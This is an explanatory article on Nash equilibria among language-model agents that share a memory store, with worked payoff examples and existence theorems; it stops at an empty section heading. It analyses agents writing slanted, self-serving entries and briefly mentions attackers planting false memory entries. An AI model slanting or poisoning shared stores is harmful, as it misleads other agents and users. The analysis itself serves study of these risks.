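# Nash equilibria among language-model agents that write to one shared knowledge store

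## Shared stores, the agents that write to them, and the game theory needed

A shared store is a body of information that several agents can read and change, and that persists between their actions. It may be a wiki, a database, a registry of tools or a folder of notes. Language-model agents are programs in which a language model reads a task and picks actions, such as running code or searching the web, until it finishes. When each agent pursues its own payoff, the best thing for it to write depends on what the others write. This situation can be studied with game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on other parties' decisions. The central idea is the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies, one per agent, from which no agent gains by changing its own alone. An equilibrium can be stable and still bad, because every agent may be doing the best it can for itself while the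 store fills with slanted entries or stays empty. Few papers study this exact game, so much of the theory comes from related work on wikis, search engines, public goods and debate.

### How an agent uses a store

A language model starts each session with no memory of earlier ones unless it is given an outside record of them. *Using agent memory*, Anthropic's manual for its agent-hosting service, describes a typical remedy. A developer attaches a memory store to a session, and the store appears in the agent's workspace as a folder of text files, which the agent reads and edits with the same tools it uses on other files. Its changes appear in every other session that shares the store. The service keeps each old version, so a person can trace which session made each change.

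*Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, describes a cycle in which an agent retrieves from the store, acts and writes back. The agent first builds a query from its task and current situation and retrieves the relevant entries. It acts on them, then selects whatever may be useful later, such as a tool's output or a lesson from a failure. The system combines this new material with what is already stored, which can mean merging duplicates, resolving contradictions or deleting old entries. When several agents write to the same store, this last step also determines whose version is kept.

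Common forms of store include vector databases, blackboards and wikis. A vector database keeps each entry with an embedding, a list of numbers computed so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers, and returns the entries whose embeddings are closest to the query's. A blackboard is a single public space that every agent reads and writes while working on a problem. *Exploring Advanced LLM Multi-Agent Systems Based on Blackboard Architecture* (2025) describes a system whose agents have no private memory and communicate only through the board. The wiki is a newer form. Agentic AI Foundation's *Agent memory* describes a proposal by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy in which a language model maintains interlinked pages that summarise source documents and leaves the documents themselves unchanged.

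The fourth form, a repository of trajectories, is the best measured. A trajectory is the step-by-step record of what an agent saw and did on a task. Kim, He and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Transactive Memory*, collected trajectories from more than thirty models and let 34 models draw on them. They cut each successful trajectory into chunks of five steps and indexed each chunk by the task, the previous five steps and what the agent was looking at just before the chunk began. An agent in the middle of a task can therefore search with its own situation and retrieve what another agent did next in a similar one. The system finds the 20 closest chunks and gives the agent one of them. A second ranking model, trained on which chunks had helped, can make that choice.

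In ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, the average success rate rose from 47% without retrieval to 55% with plain similarity search and 64% with the best ranking model. In WebArena, a set of web-browsing tasks, it rose from 18% to 20%, or two more tasks solved out of 88. The experiment added the agents' successful trajectories to the store automatically, so the agents did not choose whether to contribute. Kim and colleagues measured only the effect on readers, and they name the incentives of producers as an open problem.

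### Why share at all

The usual argument for a shared store is that it saves agents from repeating each other's work. In June 2026 Stack Overflow (2026), the question-and-answer site for programmers, announced a version for coding agents. Its example was an agent in San Francisco that spends 20 minutes on a bug another agent in London solved five minutes earlier. An agent on the new site searches first, drafts a post if it finds no answer and solves the problem itself, and reports whether other agents' fixes worked. *cq exchange*, a similar service from Mozilla.ai, gives each user a private space and access to a public commons, though at launch only Mozilla.ai's staff could add to the commons. Rezazadeh, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Collaborative Memory*, expect sharing across users within an organisation to reduce repeated inquiries and keep answers consistent.

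Much of the evidence from companies does not separate the effect of sharing from the effect of having memory at all. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* reports that the retailer Rakuten saw 97% fewer first-pass errors, but that is a customer's figure for memory in general, and an agent with good private memory might have done as well. *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026) tests sharing directly. It gave agents whose tasks depended on each other either a shared store or private ones, with the same interface. Agents with private stores used them as much as agents with a shared store did, but joint success fell to zero.

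The same experiment shows that a shared store does not guarantee that agents will exchange information. Every agent looked at the store at the start, when it was still empty. In one of the two implementations, 99 of 100 agents running GPT-6 Astra looked again after their partner's first write if their instructions included a sentence about rechecking, and none did without it. With Claude Sonnet 5, the exchange failed earlier, because the partner never wrote anything for 86 to 90 of every 100 agents.

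### Where private interests come from

If one firm runs all the agents and scores them on a common result, they have no conflict of interest. Conflict can arise in several ways, the most obvious being separate ownership. *MPAC* (2026), a proposed protocol for agents that work across organisations, defines a "principal" as whoever an agent answers to. A session is multi-principal when at least two independent principals have agents in it and none has authority over the others' agents. No one in such a session has the authority to settle a dispute. The agents may have different goals, and some may have reason to misreport what they know.

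Ownership is not the whole of it, though. Two agents inside one company can pull apart if the company scores each on its own task only. An agent that earns its score by closing tickets bears the cost of writing up a fix, while the benefit mostly goes to agents working on other tickets. Hao, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Game-Theoretic Lens on LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, treat such mixed motives as a weighted average of two payoffs:

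$$u_i = w_i x_i + (1 - w_i)\,y,$$

where $x_i$ is agent $i$'s private payoff, $y$ is the payoff of the team (both depend on what every agent does), and the weight $w_i$ runs from 0 (a pure team player) to 1 (pure self-interest). The whole expression $u_i$ is the agent's private utility, the thing it maximises. None of this requires the agent to want anything in a human sense. A training reward is enough, or an owner who keeps whichever version of the agent earns most.

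Some agents also benefit when others read what they write. For example, a seller's agent that writes descriptions of the seller's tools into a registry does better the more often other agents read them and pick those tools. Stack Overflow ties an agent's record to its owner's reputation on the site and awards reputation for verifying posts rather than creating them, presumably because rewarding creation would bring in a great many posts. Kim and colleagues suggest crediting producers for how often readers retrieve their trajectories and how much those trajectories help. Measuring help matters because credit for retrieval alone would reward agents even when their trajectories weren't useful.

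### Three causes of a damaged store

A shared store can end up with wrong entries because writes collide, because agents make honest mistakes, or because agents have an incentive to write false ones. These errors look much alike to anyone reading the store, but each cause needs a different repair.

A collision is a timing problem in which two agents read the same entry, both edit it, and the later save overwrites the earlier one. *S-Bus* (2026) had four agents write to one item at the same time under last write wins, where the newest version replaces the existing one, and found silent overwrites in all 20 trials. Database engineers have worked on this problem for decades. According to *CoAgent* (2026), current agent systems avoid it by running agents one at a time, giving each its own region, or letting each work on a copy and merging the copies at the end. Anthropic's service offers a lighter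 safeguard, in which a program can attach a fingerprint of the text it read and the update goes through only if the stored text still matches. Better sequencing eliminates collisions without changing any agent's payoff.

Honest mistakes remain even when writes are perfectly sequenced. An entry can go stale without being marked as expired, a danger that Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Always-On Agents*, stress for every kind of persistent memory. Agents can also repeat a claim until it passes for established, which *Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) counts among the standard failures.

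*No Attacker Needed* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest case of harm without any strategic motive. In it, one agent serves many users from one memory. A user asks a hospital-records agent for the five most frequent lab tests and adds that, for this user's dashboard, microbiology cultures should count as lab tests. The agent stores the exchange. Later, another user asks for the five most frequent lab tests without that preference and gets a list that includes microbiology cultures. The first user did nothing wrong and did not benefit from the second user's bad answer.

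Yang and colleagues wrote 34 such conventions, each reasonable in its original context, and classed them as semantic (what a word means), transformation (how to round or filter data) or procedural (what steps to follow). Two of their three datasets, MIMIC-III and eICU, hold hospital records, which the agent queries by writing code, reusing past solutions as templates. The third is a simulated Slack workspace in which the agent sees everyone's earlier conversations. Yang and colleagues paired each convention with up to three later tasks on related subjects, kept only tasks that the agent, running on GPT-4o, solved with a clean memory, and ran each pair three times. The contamination rate is the share of those runs whose output changed because the convention was in the store.

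| Dataset | Semantic | Transformation | Procedural | Overall | Overall, with sanitizer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-III | 59.3% | 68.9% | 44.4% | 59.6% | 41% |
| eICU | 88.9% | 66.7% | 63.6% | 70.7% | 33% |
| Slack | 83.3% | 20.0% | 66.7% | 57.4% | 6% |

The sanitizer in the last column is a language model that rewrites each exchange before it enters the store, to remove local conventions. It nearly solves the problem in Slack, where the store holds only conversation. It does much worse on hospital records because it cleans the text but not the stored code, so a rounding command or a narrow date filter stays in the template. Many of the errors are also hard to notice. Without the sanitizer, 98% of the failures on eICU were confident wrong answers, compared with 59% on MIMIC-III, where the agent more often produced no answer at all.

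These rates are weak evidence of how often contamination happens in ordinary use, because Yang and colleagues designed the conventions to clash with later tasks and GPT-4o is an old model. The study does show that a store can mislead most of its affected readers even when every writer is sincere. A label identifying whose convention it was might have fixed the lab-test entry, but no payment scheme would have.

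The remaining cause is incentives, which are the subject of everything that follows. An agent knows how its write will affect others and makes it anyway because it benefits. An attacker who plants false entries is the extreme case, but other examples include a seller who slants a product description and an agent that keeps a useful fix to itself. Neither sequencing writes nor giving agents better information helps. Governed memory systems, such as the one in *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), control who may read an entry and record where it came from. They affect incentives only to the extent that they change what an agent gains from a write.

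### The vocabulary, in one small game

Suppose two agents, A and B, have just solved the same bug. Both will meet it again, but by then neither will remember the fix. An entry in the shared store would save each of them 3 units of effort. Writing the entry takes 2 units, and a second copy saves nothing more. Each agent must decide whether to write or wait without knowing the other's choice. In each cell, A's payoff comes first.

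| | B writes | B waits |
|---|---|---|
| **A writes** | 1, 1 | 1, 3 |
| **A waits** | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |

The players are A and B. A strategy is a plan for what to do, here "write" or "wait", and a payoff is what a player gets given everyone's strategies. A best response is the strategy that gives a player the highest payoff, given the others' strategies. A's best response is to write if B waits (a payoff of 1 instead of 0) and to wait if B writes (3 instead of 1).

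A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which everyone is playing a best response to everyone else. In symbols, a profile $\sigma^*$ is an equilibrium if

$$U_i(\sigma_i^*, \sigma_{-i}^*) \ge U_i(\sigma_i, \sigma_{-i}^*)$$

for every player $i$ and every alternative $\sigma_i$, where $U_i$ is the expected payoff and $\sigma_{-i}^*$ stands for the strategies of all the others. This game has two equilibria in pure strategies, meaning strategies that pick one action for certain: A writes and B waits, or the reverse. Both give a total of 4, the most the two agents can get between them. That total is their welfare, the sum of payoffs over everyone counted.

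Each agent would rather wait while the other writes, but nothing in the game determines which one will. The game also has a third equilibrium, in mixed strategies, where each agent chooses at random with fixed probabilities. Say B writes with probability $p$. Writing gives A a payoff of 1 whatever B does, and waiting gives an expected payoff of $3p$. A is willing to randomise only if these are equal, so $p = 1/3$, and the same holds for A's probability of writing. Each agent then expects a payoff of 1, so welfare drops from 4 to 2, and the probability that neither writes the entry is $4/9$.

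If the cost of writing rises from 2 to 4, an agent that writes gets −1 whatever the other does, while an agent that waits gets 3 if the other writes and 0 if it doesn't. Waiting is now a dominant strategy, one that beats every alternative no matter what the others do, and the only equilibrium is an empty store with welfare 0. A single entry would still be worth writing, since it costs 4 and saves the two agents 6 in total, but neither agent writes it because each considers only its own saving of 3.

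### Public good or common pool

The entry in that game is what economists call a public good. One agent's use of it leaves as much for the others, so a thousand agents can read a bug fix without using it up. The full definition also requires that nobody can easily be shut out, which is true of an open wiki but not of a store behind a login. The standard worry is that people supply too little of a public good, for the same reason as in the game.

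A common-pool resource is different, because use depletes it. The textbook cases are fisheries and pastures, where each user takes too much because the others bear most of the loss. A knowledge store has the same problem when space is limited. Anthropic caps both the number of files in a memory store and the size of each, so an agent that fills a store with its own notes leaves less space for other agents. Readers' attention is scarcer still. In Kim and colleagues' trajectory repository, a reader gets one chunk per search, and the other 19 candidates go unread.

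In their experiment, three producers accounted for 98.6% of the ALFWorld index, but the other 31 supplied 31.8% of what readers retrieved, so readers' attention did not simply follow volume. However, none of the producers was trying to be retrieved.

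## Setting up the game: writes, merge rules, readers and payoffs

The bug-fix game had two agents and one possible entry. The general version has $n$ agents and a store whose contents at any moment are its state, $M$. Each agent $i$ picks a write $w_i$: it can add, edit, overwrite or delete an entry, or leave the store alone. The merge rule $F$ takes the old state and everyone's writes and produces the next state:

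$$M' = F(M, w_1, \dots, w_n).$$

The information recorded in the store limits what $F$ can do. In *MAP-Graph* (2026), a design for shared agent memory, each entry has content, an owner, a visibility setting, links to its sources and sometimes a trust label. If a store keeps only the text, $F$ cannot treat an entry differently because of who wrote it.

The read rule $R$ decides which entries a reader sees. A common rule is a vector database's similarity search, which returns the $k$ closest entries. *MEMSAD* (2026) writes out this rule in a study of attacks on agent memory. Many agents also keep private notes. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) writes what such an agent sees as the union of two searches, one in its own store and one in the shared store.

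Agent $i$'s payoff is then

$$u_i = g_i(R(M')) + v_i(Q(M')) - c_i(w_i).$$

The first term, $g_i$, is the agent's private gain from what readers see. In the second term, $Q(M')$ is the store's quality and $v_i$ is the value of that quality to agent $i$ when it uses the store itself. The last term is the payoff the agent loses by writing. In the bug-fix game, $g_i$ was zero, $v_i$ was 3 if the store held at least one copy of the fix, and writing reduced the payoff by 2. For a seller's agent, most of the payoff may come from $g_i$.

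In the one-shot version, all the agents write at the same time, readers use $M'$ once, and the game ends.

### A solved example: slanted entries

Suppose five firms each have an agent that describes the firm's tool in a shared registry and also uses the registry to find tools. An agent can write an accurate description or a slanted one. A slanted entry gives its author $b$ in extra business and costs each of the $n$ agents $d$ in time wasted on unsuitable tools. The author's agent pays $d$ too, because in a later session it has no memory of having exaggerated. If $s_i$ is 1 when agent $i$ slants and 0 when it doesn't, then

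$$u_i = b\,s_i - d\,(s_1 + \dots + s_n).$$

Take $n = 5$, $b = 3$ and $d = 2$.

| Other agents that slant | Payoff from an accurate entry | Payoff from a slanted entry |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | −2 | −1 |
| 2 | −4 | −3 |
| 3 | −6 | −5 |
| 4 | −8 | −7 |

Slanting always raises an agent's payoff by $b - d = 1$. Hao and colleagues call this quantity the deviation gain, meaning the most an agent can gain by changing only its own strategy. Slanting is therefore dominant, so all five agents slant and each ends with $b - nd = -7$. If they had all written accurate entries, each would have received 0.

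Slanting is dominant when $b > d$, and each slanted entry lowers total welfare when $b < nd$. Equilibrium play does harm when both conditions hold:

$$d < b < nd.$$

Here that means any $b$ between 2 and 10. Below 2 nobody slants, and above 10 the authors gain more from slanting than all five agents lose. Adding agents raises only the upper limit, so a bigger group has a wider harmful range. The gap exists because of the write externality, as each author nets 1 and imposes a combined loss of 8 on the other four.

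The upper limit holds only if $b$ is new value. If the author's 3 units are sales taken from the other four firms, the gain and loss cancel in the sum, and slanting lowers welfare however large $b$ is.

The registry may also have $m$ outside readers, who use it but never write to it. If each of them also loses $d$ per slanted entry, the agents' incentives stay the same, because no agent counts the outsiders' losses, but the harmful range becomes $d < b < (n+m)d$. With 20 outside readers, the upper limit rises from 10 to 50. At $b = 12$, for example, universal slanting leaves each of the five agents 2 units better off and each outsider 10 units worse off, for a total of $10 - 200 = -190$. All five agents would vote to allow it, so a rule chosen only by the writers may not protect outside readers.

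### What the merge rule changes

The example assumed append, under which every entry stays:

$$F(M, w_1, \dots, w_n) = M \cup \{w_1, \dots, w_n\}.$$

Now suppose the registry has a single slot, for a recommended tool, and the last write wins. All five agents write at once, and each is equally likely to land last. An agent's choice matters only if its write survives, and in that case slanting still brings it $b - d$ more than accuracy, so the agents slant under the same condition as before. The harmful range is also the same, but only one slanted entry survives, so total welfare is −7 instead of −35, or −1.4 per agent on average. This calculation leaves out any effort agents put into being last, for instance by rewriting the slot repeatedly.

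Approval first adds a test $A$ that a write must pass:

$$F(M, w_1, \dots, w_n) = M \cup \{w_i : A(w_i, M) = 1\}.$$

Suppose a checker rejects each slanted entry with probability $r$. Slanting then brings the author $(1-r)(b-d)$ on average, which is smaller than before but still positive. With $r = 0.8$, all five agents still slant, and each loses 1.4 on average. So a good checker can remove most of the damage without giving anyone a reason to write accurately. To create that reason, the author has to lose something when an entry is rejected, even if it is only the chance to post an accurate one.

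The outcome also depends on who approves entries. *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (2026) describes Memory-R1, a system in which a single manager agent makes every change to the store. In *Deliberative Curation* (2026), the agents exchange structured arguments and then vote, with votes weighted by reputation. If the five agents in the example vote by simple majority and can recognise slant, the four who did not write a slanted entry each lose 2 units from it and should vote against it. A pact among three agents to approve each other's entries would leave each member with $3 - 6 = -3$ at $b = 3$. At $b = 7$, each member would gain 1 and the other two agents would each lose 6. Even then, every member would do better by breaking the pact and voting against its partners' entries, so the pact needs repeated dealings or a common owner to last.

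*CoMem* (Yu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) uses task results instead of votes to decide which lessons agents share. An agent keeps new lessons in a private store. A lesson moves to the shared pool once the agent has used it often enough and the agent's average task score when using it is at least the historical average. This works well when the agents share a task. But if each agent had its own private score, a slanted entry that reliably helped its author could pass the same test.

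Other merge rules also create incentives. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* lists one that averages the agents' claims, weighted by each agent's confidence. An agent that wants the result close to its own claim should always report full confidence, and if every agent does so, the rule becomes a plain average. *LatticeMind* (2026) proposes different updates for different kinds of conflict. For example, an authoritative policy displaces a stale note. A self-interested agent would want its entries to count as authoritative.

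### When the store carries over

In the repeated version, the state after one round is the starting point for the next:

$$M_{t+1} = F(M_t, w_{1,t}, \dots, w_{n,t}).$$

Each agent maximises the sum of its payoffs over all rounds, with a payoff $t$ rounds away multiplied by $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much future payoffs count. This is a stochastic game, in which the next state depends on the current state and the players' actions. A strategy is now a rule for choosing what to write based on everything the agent has observed, including what the others wrote earlier.

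Persistent entries can change the answer even if no agent reacts to another's slanting. Suppose a slanted entry earns its author $b$ once, through a single sale, but stays in the store and lowers every agent's payoff by $d$ in each round. The author's own loss is then $d + \gamma d + \gamma^2 d + \dots = d/(1-\gamma)$. With $d = 2$ and $\gamma = 0.5$, the loss is 4, more than the gain of $b = 3$, so an agent that expects to stay won't slant. An agent that leaves after one round loses only 2 and still slants, while the four that remain lose 4 each. Stores often outlast the agents that write to them, so this second case is a realistic worry.

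What agents read also affects what they write. *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory* (2026) measured this by stopping agents from reading a store that accepted everything they proposed. With one proprietary family of models, proposed entries per test case fell from 8.3 to 2.2, but the total number of false entries written only fell from 28 to 27. The falsehoods came from the agents' outside information, and reading the store mostly led agents to agree with them. None of these agents had a reason to mislead, so the result describes how honest errors spread.

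A strategic agent might use the carry-over on purpose. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) notes that an agent could gain an advantage by choosing not to record something, and that finding the right equilibrium concept is subtle when players shape their own memory.

### Who the player is

So far we have treated each agent as a player, but someone chose its model, prompt and tools. Madmon and Tennenholtz, in *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare*, treat the people or firms that deploy the agents as the players. Each deployer picks a model, a prompt, tools and training. The agents then interact, and the deployers receive the payoffs.

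In their worked example, two firms send agents to bargain over a contract. The first firm chooses between a strong, costly model and a cheap one. The second has the same choice and can also give its agent a tool for looking up market prices, which improves its bargaining position. Whatever the other firm does, each does best with the cheap model, and the second does best with the tool as well. Both therefore get a payoff of 3.90, though both would do better with strong models and no tool, which would give them 3.91 and 4.23. Banning the tool leads to an equilibrium in which both firms use cheap models and get 4.62 and 3.85. That is the highest total in the example, although the second firm loses slightly from the ban.

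The choice of player also changes the solution of the slanting game. If one firm owns two of the five agents and adds up their payoffs, the firm gains 3 and loses 4 from each slanted entry, so its agents write accurately while the other three slant. In general, a firm with $k$ agents slants only when $b > kd$. Treating each agent as a separate player when firms make the decisions can therefore overstate the amount of slanting.

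The player here is the agent's owner, although the model picks the words, because the owner can change the prompt, the context and the model. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) found that language-model agents tended to cooperate instead of converging to a Nash equilibrium when their prompts covered several rounds and the context made clear that the game was not zero-sum, but those results depended on the prompt, the context and the exact model. If an accurate agent earns its firm 1 unit less than a slanting one, the firm has a reason to rewrite the prompt or switch models. *Reasoning and Behavioral Equilibria in LLM-Nash Games* (2025) takes a middle position and treats the prompt as the strategy.

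During a session, the model and prompt are fixed, and the agent may not be choosing its best response. Over months, owners can compare results and replace models or prompts that earn less, so treating the firm, rather than the agent, as the player usually better predicts what a registry will look like. The exception is when all five firms use the same developer's model, because the developer, unlike any single firm, could change all five agents at once by training the model to refuse to slant.

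### Harm compared with what

An equilibrium is harmful only relative to a baseline. The baseline could be the achievable store that would give the highest welfare, the store before play, or an arrangement in which each agent keeps a separate private store. The same equilibrium can be harmful relative to one baseline but not another.

Suppose that in the five-agent example a fully accurate registry is worth 12 to each agent, the registry before the round was worth 6, and a private store would be worth 3. If all five agents slant what they write, each gets 7 less than under full accuracy, so the equilibrium registry is worth 5. This is still better than private stores, so an operator asking only whether agents should share would conclude that the registry works. But the last round lowered the registry's value from 6 to 5, which matters to an operator deciding whether to keep it open for writing.

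The best achievable store is the right baseline for judging a merge rule, because the comparison shows how much value is lost to the agents' incentives. In a related point about the price of anarchy, *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) describes a gap of the size the equilibrium predicts as "the system working as specified" and attributes a larger one to the agents' failure to learn. In the example, if the registry were worth only 4 to each agent, slanting would account for 7 of the missing 8 units, and the remaining unit would have to come from something else, perhaps honest mistakes.

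The private baseline can be very low or quite high, depending on the task. It was zero in *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*, where the tasks required agents to exchange information. On such tasks even a badly slanted store may beat private notes. On other tasks, agents have a good alternative to the store. *Internal APIs Are All You Need* (Tham, Mac Gregor Garcia and Hahn, 2026) describes Unbrowse, a shared index of the routes through which websites load their own data. An agent can always find a route itself with a browser, so it should use the index only if the fee is lower than the expected cost of rediscovery. Across 94 sites, a stored route took 0.95 seconds on average and browser automation took 3.4 seconds. A flawed index could remain worth its fee for a long time while being far worse than the best achievable one.

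Yu and colleagues' definition of "memory pollution" relies mainly on the store before play. They let $\mathcal{M}_t$ be the shared memory at time $t$ and say that its quality declines for two reasons when all agents write everything into it. One is that unverified trial and error and lucky successes accumulate. The other is that specialised agents become alike, which they write as

$$\lim_{t \to \infty} H(\pi_{a_i} \parallel \pi_{a_j}) = 0 \quad \text{for all agents } a_i, a_j,$$

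where $\pi_{a_i}$ is agent $a_i$'s policy, its rule for choosing actions, and $H$ measures how far two policies differ. The formula alone doesn't establish harm, since five agents that had all learned the best policy would satisfy it too. The definition also contains no payoffs. Its agents write indiscriminately, and nobody gains from the pollution.

Their experiments use a different baseline, agents with no memory, which should be easier to beat than agents with private stores. They tested G-Memory, which all agents read and write, in four multi-agent systems on ALFWorld and on a set of planning problems, with DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the model. Agents using G-Memory scored lower than agents with no memory in five of the eight combinations, by as much as 13 percentage points. Agents using *CoMem*, with its private stores and promotion test, scored higher than agents with no memory in all eight.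 So a shared store can be worse than no memory even when agents have no conflict of interest, and a study of slanting needs a control group of agents with no reason to slant.

### Published versions of the game

Each part of this model is standard, but no published paper appears to combine several agents with private payoffs writing to one memory, a proof that an equilibrium exists, and a calculation of how much welfare is lost at that equilibrium. *EQUIMEM* (Meng, Narvekar and colleagues, 2026) comes closest, with a game in which one agent per round proposes an entry and the others vote on it, but it measures how well entries fit the existing memory rather than the sum of payoffs.

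Mumcu and Yilmaz (2026), in *Socially-Weighted Alignment*, have the right general form. Their $n$ agents act in an environment whose state can include shared memory, and they define a Nash equilibrium over discounted payoffs. The case they solve, however, concerns capacity. Agent $i$ demands an amount $x_i$ of a resource with capacity $C$, the total demand is $X$, and the agent receives

$$R_i = x_i - \frac{\beta}{n}\max(0,\, X - C).$$

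Once demand exceeds capacity, each additional unit gives its user a benefit of 1 and imposes a loss of $\beta/n$ on each agent. Substituting $b = 1$ and $d = \beta/n$ into the slanting condition gives $1 < \beta < n$, the exact range where their agents overuse the resource and all end up worse off.

They then ask how much weight $\lambda$ an agent would have to put on the group's average payoff, with the remaining weight on its own, before it stopped adding to the overload. The answer is $(n-\beta)/(n-1)$. The same calculation for slanting gives

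$$\lambda^* = \frac{n(b-d)}{(n-1)\,b},$$

or about 0.42 in the running example. In a simulation with five agents and a predicted threshold of 0.85, overload fell sharply near that value for five small language models. The models only suggested possible demands, though, and a formula scored them and picked one. The experiment is therefore better evidence for the inequality than for how language models behave when left to choose.

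Other related models leave out a different part of the game. In *A Dynamic Approach to Collaborative Document Writing*, Finanser and Talmon (2025) let agents propose paragraphs and vote on them, and study whether the document stabilises and how much welfare it produces. *A framework for single and multi-agent human-AI curiosity ecosystems* (2026) gives each agent a private value for answering a question, plus credit for what it adds to a shared stock of knowledge that decays as it goes stale, but does not model slanted entries. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes agents that rationally pursue their owners' goals and together degrade a shared resource, but its examples are service limits, reservoirs and power lines.

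Work on actual shared stores tends not to include an equilibrium analysis. Tham and colleagues leave it to future work, including the question of when agents contribute too little to the index. *Governed Collaborative Memory as Artificial Selection in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) compares shared memory to a commons that needs boundaries, monitoring and a way to settle disputes. It presents its design as a hypothesis and does not claim to prove it optimal. The condition $d < b < nd$ follows from its assumptions by elementary algebra, but nobody seems to have measured $b$ and $d$ for a working store.

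## When an equilibrium exists

The slanting game was easy to solve because slanting was dominant. In most stores, an agent's best write depends on what the others write, so it is not obvious that any combination of strategies is stable. Several theorems prove that an equilibrium exists under different assumptions about the writes and the payoffs. If a store limits the length of entries, a one-shot game on it always has an equilibrium. It is usually harder to determine whether the game has a pure equilibrium, which matters because the contents of the store may never settle in a mixed one.

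### Finite sets of writes

In *Non-Cooperative Games*, Nash (1951) proved that every game with finitely many players and finitely many pure strategies has at least one equilibrium, possibly a mixed one. The payoffs can be any numbers, so the theorem covers every merge rule and every read rule. What an agent can write must be limited, however, to keep the number of pure strategies finite. If an entry can hold up to 1,000 characters drawn from 100 symbols, there are about $10^{2000}$ possible entries, which is still finite.

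The proof uses a rule that shifts each agent's probabilities towards actions that do better than its current mixture. Suppose both agents in the bug-fix game write with probability 1/2. Writing then has an expected payoff of 1, and waiting has an expected payoff of 1.5, which is 0.25 more than the mixture's 1.25. The rule adds this 0.25 to the weight on waiting and rescales the weights to sum to 1, which lowers the probability of writing from 0.5 to 0.4. When both agents write with probability 1/3, neither action does better than the mixture, so the rule changes nothing. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that a continuous rule of this kind leaves at least one set of strategies unchanged, and any such set is an equilibrium. The proof does not establish that applying the rule repeatedly would lead to an equilibrium.

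Nash also proved that every finite game has a symmetric equilibrium, one in which interchangeable players use the same strategy. In the bug-fix game, this is the mixed equilibrium, the worst of the three. This is a concern for stores whose agents all run the same model with the same prompt, because the agents don't differ in any way that would determine which of them should write.

Knowing that an equilibrium exists doesn't help much in finding it. *LLM Active Alignment* (2026) points out that computing a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems in PPAD, a class of problems that always have a solution. Finding an equilibrium is even harder with language-model agents because they have too many possible strategies to list.

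If entries have no length limit, an equilibrium may not exist. Suppose two agents compete for one slot worth 1, the longer entry wins, and there is no penalty for length. Whatever probabilities A assigns to different lengths, B can choose a length that almost certainly beats A's and get a payoff close to 1. A can do the same to B. They can't both get nearly 1 from a single slot, so no pair of strategies is an equilibrium, even approximately. This is close to a game that the statistician Abraham Wald published in 1945.

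*All Games Have Equilibria* (Khan, Pedersen and Stinchcombe, 2026) shows that every game with bounded payoffs has an equilibrium if the definition of a mixed strategy is widened. Under the wider definition, a strategy can give probability 0 to each particular length and probability 1 to all lengths together, which amounts to writing an entry longer than any number one could name. No agent could write such an entry, but some of these equilibria are limits of equilibria in larger and larger finite games, and a store that caps the length of entries is a finite game. With a cap of $L$ characters, both agents write exactly $L$ characters, and raising the cap only produces longer entries. So a cap ensures that an equilibrium exists, but the agents may just be padding their entries in that equilibrium.

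### Writes that come down to a number

Some writes are choices of a number, such as a rating, a price or an amount of effort. In 1952, Gérard Debreu, Irving Glicksberg and Ky Fan each published a version of a theorem that guarantees a pure equilibrium for such choices under three conditions. Each agent must choose from a closed and bounded range, payoffs must change continuously with everyone's choices, and each agent's payoff must be quasi-concave in its own choice. For a single number, quasi-concave means that once the payoff starts to fall as the number increases, it never rises again.

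Take a store that records an estimated delivery time by averaging two agents' reports. The true figure is 50 hours. Agent A would like the store to show 60 and agent B would like it to show 40, and each also loses something by misreporting. If $x_A$ and $x_B$ are the reports, let A's payoff be

$$u_A = -\left(\frac{x_A + x_B}{2} - 60\right)^2 - (x_A - 50)^2,$$

and let B's be the same with 40 in place of 60. Each payoff is continuous and has a single peak in the agent's own report. In the only equilibrium, A reports 55 and B reports 45. The store shows the correct 50, so neither agent has moved it, but each ends with −125 instead of the −100 it would have had if both had been honest.

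Glicksberg's theorem still gives a mixed equilibrium when payoffs are continuous but have more than one peak. An agent might do well with a very short entry or a very thorough one, but badly with anything in between. The bigger limitation is that most writes are text. No entry is halfway between two paragraphs in the way that 50 is halfway between 40 and 60, so the theorem applies only when a model of the store reduces each write to a quantity.

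### Games with a potential

Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley showed in 1996 that a different property also produces a pure equilibrium, without any need for the writes to be numbers. A game has a potential if there is one function $P$ of everyone's writes that changes by exactly as much as an agent's payoff whenever that agent alone changes its write:

$$P(w_i', w_{-i}) - P(w_i, w_{-i}) = u_i(w_i', w_{-i}) - u_i(w_i, w_{-i}).$$

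With finitely many possible writes, some combination maximizes $P$. That combination is a pure equilibrium, because any change that benefited an agent would also raise $P$. Agents can also reach a pure equilibrium by calculating only their own payoffs. If they take turns and each changes its write only when it gains, $P$ rises with every change, so no combination repeats and the process must stop.

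The slanting game has the potential $P = (b-d)(s_1 + \dots + s_n)$, which in the running example equals the number of slanted entries. Starting from five accurate descriptions, each switch to slanting raises $P$ by 1 and lowers welfare by 7, until all five entries are slanted and welfare is −35. A potential therefore helps predict where a store will settle, but it doesn't ensure that the outcome is good.

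Even in a game with a potential, agents may never reach an equilibrium if they respond at the same time instead of taking turns. The bug-fix game has a potential, equal to 1 if nobody writes, 2 if one agent writes and 0 if both do. But if both agents are waiting and respond at the same moment, both write. Each then sees that its copy was unnecessary and waits next time, and this cycle can repeat forever. Other store games have no potential. Suppose a seller gains when its entry resembles a rival's, because it then appears in searches for the rival, while the rival gains by being distinct. One of them always has a reason to rewrite its entry, so the game has no pure equilibrium. Contests over search ranking can also lack one.

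### Stores that carry over between rounds

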